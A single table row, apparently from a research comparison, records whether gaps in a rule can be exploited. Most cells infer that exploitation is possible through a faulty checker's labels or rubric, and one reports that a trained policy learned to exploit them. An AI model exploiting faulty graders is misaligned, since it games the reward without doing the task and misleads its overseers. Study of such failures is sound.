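| Gaps in a rule | Inferred: possible through a faulty checker's labels | Inferred: possible through a faulty checker's labels | Inferred: possible through a faulty checker's labels | Tested: a policy learned to exploit them | Inferred: possible through a faulty rubric or faulty labels |
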